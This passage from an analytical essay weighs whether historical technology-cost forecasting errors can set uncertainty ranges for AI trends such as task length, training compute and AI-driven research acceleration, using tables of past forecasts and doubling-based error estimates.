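This curve describes the slower technologies about as plausibly as a line does, but at 1.19 it gives a volatility of only 0.57, which makes the two-year error factor 3 instead of 6. The choice between a line and a curve hardly matters for solar panels, but for AI the line gives twice the error factor that the curve does.

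### The case for borrowing the historical errors

Farmer and Lafond's strongest evidence is that one error distribution fitted products as different as milk, polyester and memory chips, after they adjusted for each product's drift and volatility. Their formula doesn't include what a technology is made of or why it improves. They tested only unit costs, "for the simple reason that we have data for it" and because costs are comparable across technologies. They chose this measure for convenience, so their test leaves open whether other measures of progress behave the same way.

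Farmer and Lafond's second argument is that the historical errors already include the effects of structural breaks, the sudden bends that might also occur in an AI trend. They judge these breaks too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Forecasting rules with an extra constant also do worse than simpler ones, which is a reason to distrust elaborate curves for AI.

The AI cases give some support to the last point. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to task length matched past data closely but failed within weeks, while a plain exponential with the recent doubling time stayed within a factor of two for 21 months. The AI cases give less support to the argument about breaks. Task length, the capability index and training compute have each changed pace at least once in about a decade, and all three records are short. A formula tuned mostly to data on chemicals and milk may assume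 too few breaks for series like these.

Several authors have applied this thinking to AI. Wagenvoort and colleagues name AI among the transitions that need forecasting and describe their procedure as "a validated method to forecast any technology that follows an S-curve". Their method applies to how widely people use AI, which has a ceiling, but not to how capable AI becomes. *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* claims more broadly that forecasting frameworks developed for other systems transfer to AI without major changes.

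Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues for treating AI as a black box unless a critic can offer a model of its causes. Its default is Lindy's law, which says that a process of unknown cause will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t/(T + t)

With T = 7 and t = 2, that is 2/9, or 22%.

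The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. The essay counts from 2019, the usual date for the start of large-scale training, but by its own rule the count should restart at the last change in the trend, and task length began to double faster around 2024. Counting from the middle of that year, the trend was about two and a half years old in late 2026, and the chance of another change within two years is 44%. Lindy's law also gives the chance of a change but not its size or direction. For hard disks in 2013, with 19 years of data, it would have given a 32% chance of a change within nine years, but it would not have shown that the forecast would end up 64 times too low.

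### Few independent series, built from record-setting models

According to Sarma and colleagues, AI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts it would need for calibration. Dozens of benchmarks and indexes exist, but they mostly measure the same models. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score C predicts METR's results well (R² = 0.85) through the formula

task length in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

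The relationship between capability score and task length has held on later data. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 on the current index equals about 3.3 on the original scale, which converts to a task length of about 35 hours. METR reported about 40 hours. Growth also sped up in both series in 2024, by a factor of 1.95 for the capability score and about 1.75 for task length.

Such close agreement makes each measure more believable, but it also means that a good forecast of one adds little evidence once the other has been scored. Four of the nine dated forecasts in the table are for AI, and those four cover only two quantities. This objection is sound, but because it rules out building an error distribution from AI data alone, it is a reason to borrow one from elsewhere.

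The way researchers choose models also makes AI trends look steadier than cost trends. An AI trend usually follows only models that set a record when they came out, so it can flatten but not decline, whereas a cost series records whatever the product cost each year, including rises.

A new record also tends to be a poor starting point for a forecast, because some of its lead comes from luck or unusual design. AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute, which made the error of OpenAI's trend about 20 times larger. Starting from a fitted line is often safer for records, although Farmer and Lafond forecast costs more accurately by starting from the latest price, since shocks to prices tend to last. An unusually high starting point doesn't explain the error in the task-length forecast, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the long-term trend, which should have made the forecast too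 high, but the forecast was too low.

### Measures of ability instead of cost

Nguyen and Fithian found that equal ratios on METR's task-length scale can be very unequal in difficulty, so an error factor of five could be a large mistake at one point on the scale and a small one at another. Price forecasts don't have this problem, because a halving in price means the same thing to every buyer.

The scale can also change with the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated its trend on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the two rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of 2.2, although the models being measured had not changed. Cost series have similar problems when researchers use different sources, as the wind power studies showed, but the price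 of aluminium does not depend on a choice of test tasks.

AI models may also perform differently on tests than in real work. Naam compared the task lengths at which the same models succeed 80% of the time, and found that values extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times those from real work inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. An accurate forecast of METR's measure could therefore be wrong by that much about real work.

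In a related argument in Epoch AI's newsletter, the author accepts extrapolation as a well-tested method in other fields but thinks it works for AI only on tasks that models can already do with at least minimal skill. Most future economic gains should come from tasks that AI cannot yet do, so a forecaster who extends current scores would greatly underestimate progress. The jump on ARC-AGI-3, where leading models started near zero, fits this argument.

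This objection is weaker for AI quantities that are unit costs. The 49% yearly rise in AI chips' performance per dollar is a drift of 0.40, well within the historical range. With three years of data, the historical formula gives a two-year error factor of about 2.0 around a central forecast of a 2.2-fold improvement. The historical error rates apply more directly to this trend than to the other AI trends considered here. They apply less well to the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which falls five- to tenfold a year. That is a drift of 1.6 to 2.3, again well beyond the historical data.

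### Inputs that may stop growing

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the length of tasks AI can complete as depending on training compute and better algorithms, which also come from spending on compute. Both task length and training compute grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025. In the model, task length can therefore keep growing at its old rate only if compute does too.

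If compute growth slowed from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, its growth rate on a log scale would halve. If growth in task length slowed in proportion, the doubling time would rise from seven months to 14. Task length would then grow 3.3-fold over two years instead of about 11-fold, and extrapolating the old trend would overestimate it by a factor of 3.3.

So far the known data do not show this link. The largest known training run did not grow between July 2025 and September 2026, yet task length rose from under two hours to about 40 hours by November 2026. Undisclosed runs and experiments may have used much more compute, so the model could still be right if compute is defined more broadly. But a forecaster who had lowered the task-length trend because disclosed training runs had stopped growing would have made an already inaccurate forecast less accurate.

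Other technologies have also depended on inputs. Solar power relied on subsidies and DRAM on huge investments in factories, and the historical errors include the effects of changes in such support. AI differs in degree, because an input that grows fivefold a year will reach a limit of money, chips or electricity much sooner than one that grows by 10%. A slowdown in inputs is therefore a better reason to expect slower AI progress over ten years than over one.

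### AI that speeds up AI research

AI may now be improving AI, and this is the one objection with no clear historical parallel. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, but hardware such as memory chips cannot do research. If the feedback is strong, the drift (the average rate of improvement) will keep rising. Farmer and Lafond note that when the drift changes over time, squared errors can grow faster than the square of the horizon. They found no sign of this in the cost data, so their formula does not allow for it.

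METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

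Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), provides more open but much narrower evidence. Participants with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task was to make one training script run faster, so the result is weak evidence about research as a whole.

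In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI had progressed 1.7 times faster than its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that outcome had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own detailed model. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

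Most of the methods they used to date this milestone are themselves simple extrapolations:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
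| Run their detailed model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but the methods share much of their evidence, so the spread understates the uncertainty. The extrapolations also assume that a particular value on each scale corresponds to the milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) called this a major weakness of forecasts based on task length. Nobody knows what task length would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite length would.

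Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but doubts that an explosive acceleration must follow. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, that labour produces more effective research, and that research produces better AI. The recent speed-up is strong evidence for the first link. For the second, it shows only that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet cancelled the benefit of extra labour. That shortage could still slow progress later, and the advantages of some better algorithms may appear only in larger training runs.

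Public measures do not yet show the doubled pace. Task length doubled every 119 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The rate was the same from Opus 4.5 to METR's November 2026 update, or every 97 days if GPT-6 Astra is counted from mid-September. The capability index also rose at close to its usual rate between March and September 2026. METR's estimate concerns one company, and perhaps models that the company had not released, so it could be correct even though public measures do not show the same pace. Measurements of very long tasks are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate speed-up.

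An earlier forecast, AI 2027, shows the risk of assuming acceleration too soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's effect on research speed was five months ahead of the same scenario. The two results measure different things, but together they suggest that AI speeds up research enough to justify widening the range of an AI forecast, mainly upwards, but not yet enough to support a precise accelerating curve.

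### Years or doublings

A typical product in the cost data takes about ten years to halve in price, while task length in METR's long-term trend doubles every seven months, about 17 times as fast. If AI is an ordinary technology that improves faster, two years of its progress would correspond to 34 years for the typical product, and six years of AI data to about 100 years. On this view, the AI record is not short, because six years of task lengths cover about ten doublings, while 33 years of solar prices cover fewer than five halvings.

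Speeding up a random walk by a factor of s multiplies both its yearly drift and its yearly variance by s. Its volatility, a standard deviation, therefore rises only with the square root of s. If technologies differed only in this speed, volatility would be proportional to the square root of drift, and the error would depend only on how many doublings ahead a forecast reached.

Farmer and Lafond's curve has a power of 0.72 (standard error 0.06), which means fast technologies are more erratic per doubling than slow ones. Their selection of technologies probably exaggerates this, so the true power may be nearer 0.5.

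The choice greatly affects a two-year forecast of task length from February 2025. Each row below has a median of 10.6 hours. The "typical product" has a drift of 0.07 and a volatility of 0.073.

| Basis for the error range | Error factor, one standard deviation | 95% range for February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product, two years ahead | 1.15 | 8 to 14 hours |
| Typical product, the same number of doublings ahead | 2.0 | 2.8 to 40 hours |
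| Volatility from the historical curve | 3.0 | 1.2 to 94 hours |
| Volatility from the historical line | 6.0 | 19 minutes to 355 hours |

Models had already reached about 40 hours by November 2026, three months before the forecast date. That rules out the first row, which comes from assuming that two-year errors for AI will resemble those for chemicals. It also makes the second row doubtful.

As a broader test, the next table compares how many doublings (or halvings, for prices) past forecasts of fast-moving technologies predicted with how many happened. The last two columns give the size of the error in standard deviations, so a value above about two falls outside a 95% range.

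| Forecast | Doublings predicted | Doublings that happened | Error, volatility from the historical line | Error, counting in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, 2013 to 2023 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| DRAM, 2013 to 2022 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Hard disks, 2013 to 2022 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| DNA sequencing, 2013 to 2022 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Training compute, OpenAI's trend | 27 | 12 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
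| Training compute, 2022 trend | 10.2 | 10.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Task length, seven-month doubling | 3.0 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Task length, 104-day doubling | 6.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Counting in doublings gives ranges that are much too narrow. Five of the eight errors fall outside them, including the errors for all three older fast technologies. The historical line's ranges cover every case, but partly because they are very wide. These eight errors are too few, and too closely related, to show whether the line or the curve is better.

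Doublings are still a useful way to compare the errors. Of the 27 doublings that OpenAI's forecast predicted, 12 happened, or about 43%, compared with 30% for DRAM and 19% for hard disks. AI compute was therefore not unusually hard to predict for a fast technology. Growth slowed by more than half, which is a familiar kind of forecasting error, but the forecast covered so many doublings that it was off by a factor of 48,000, far more than the other forecasts.

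The same arithmetic applies to the current trend. Faisal reports that task length was doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. Extending that for a year from 40 hours gives about 400 hours. With three years of data at the faster pace and volatility taken from the historical curve, the 95% range is about 54 to 3,000 hours, or just over one working week to a year and a half of full-time work. With the historical line, the bottom of the range falls below the current 40 hours, so even a complete halt in the growth of task length would fall within the range.
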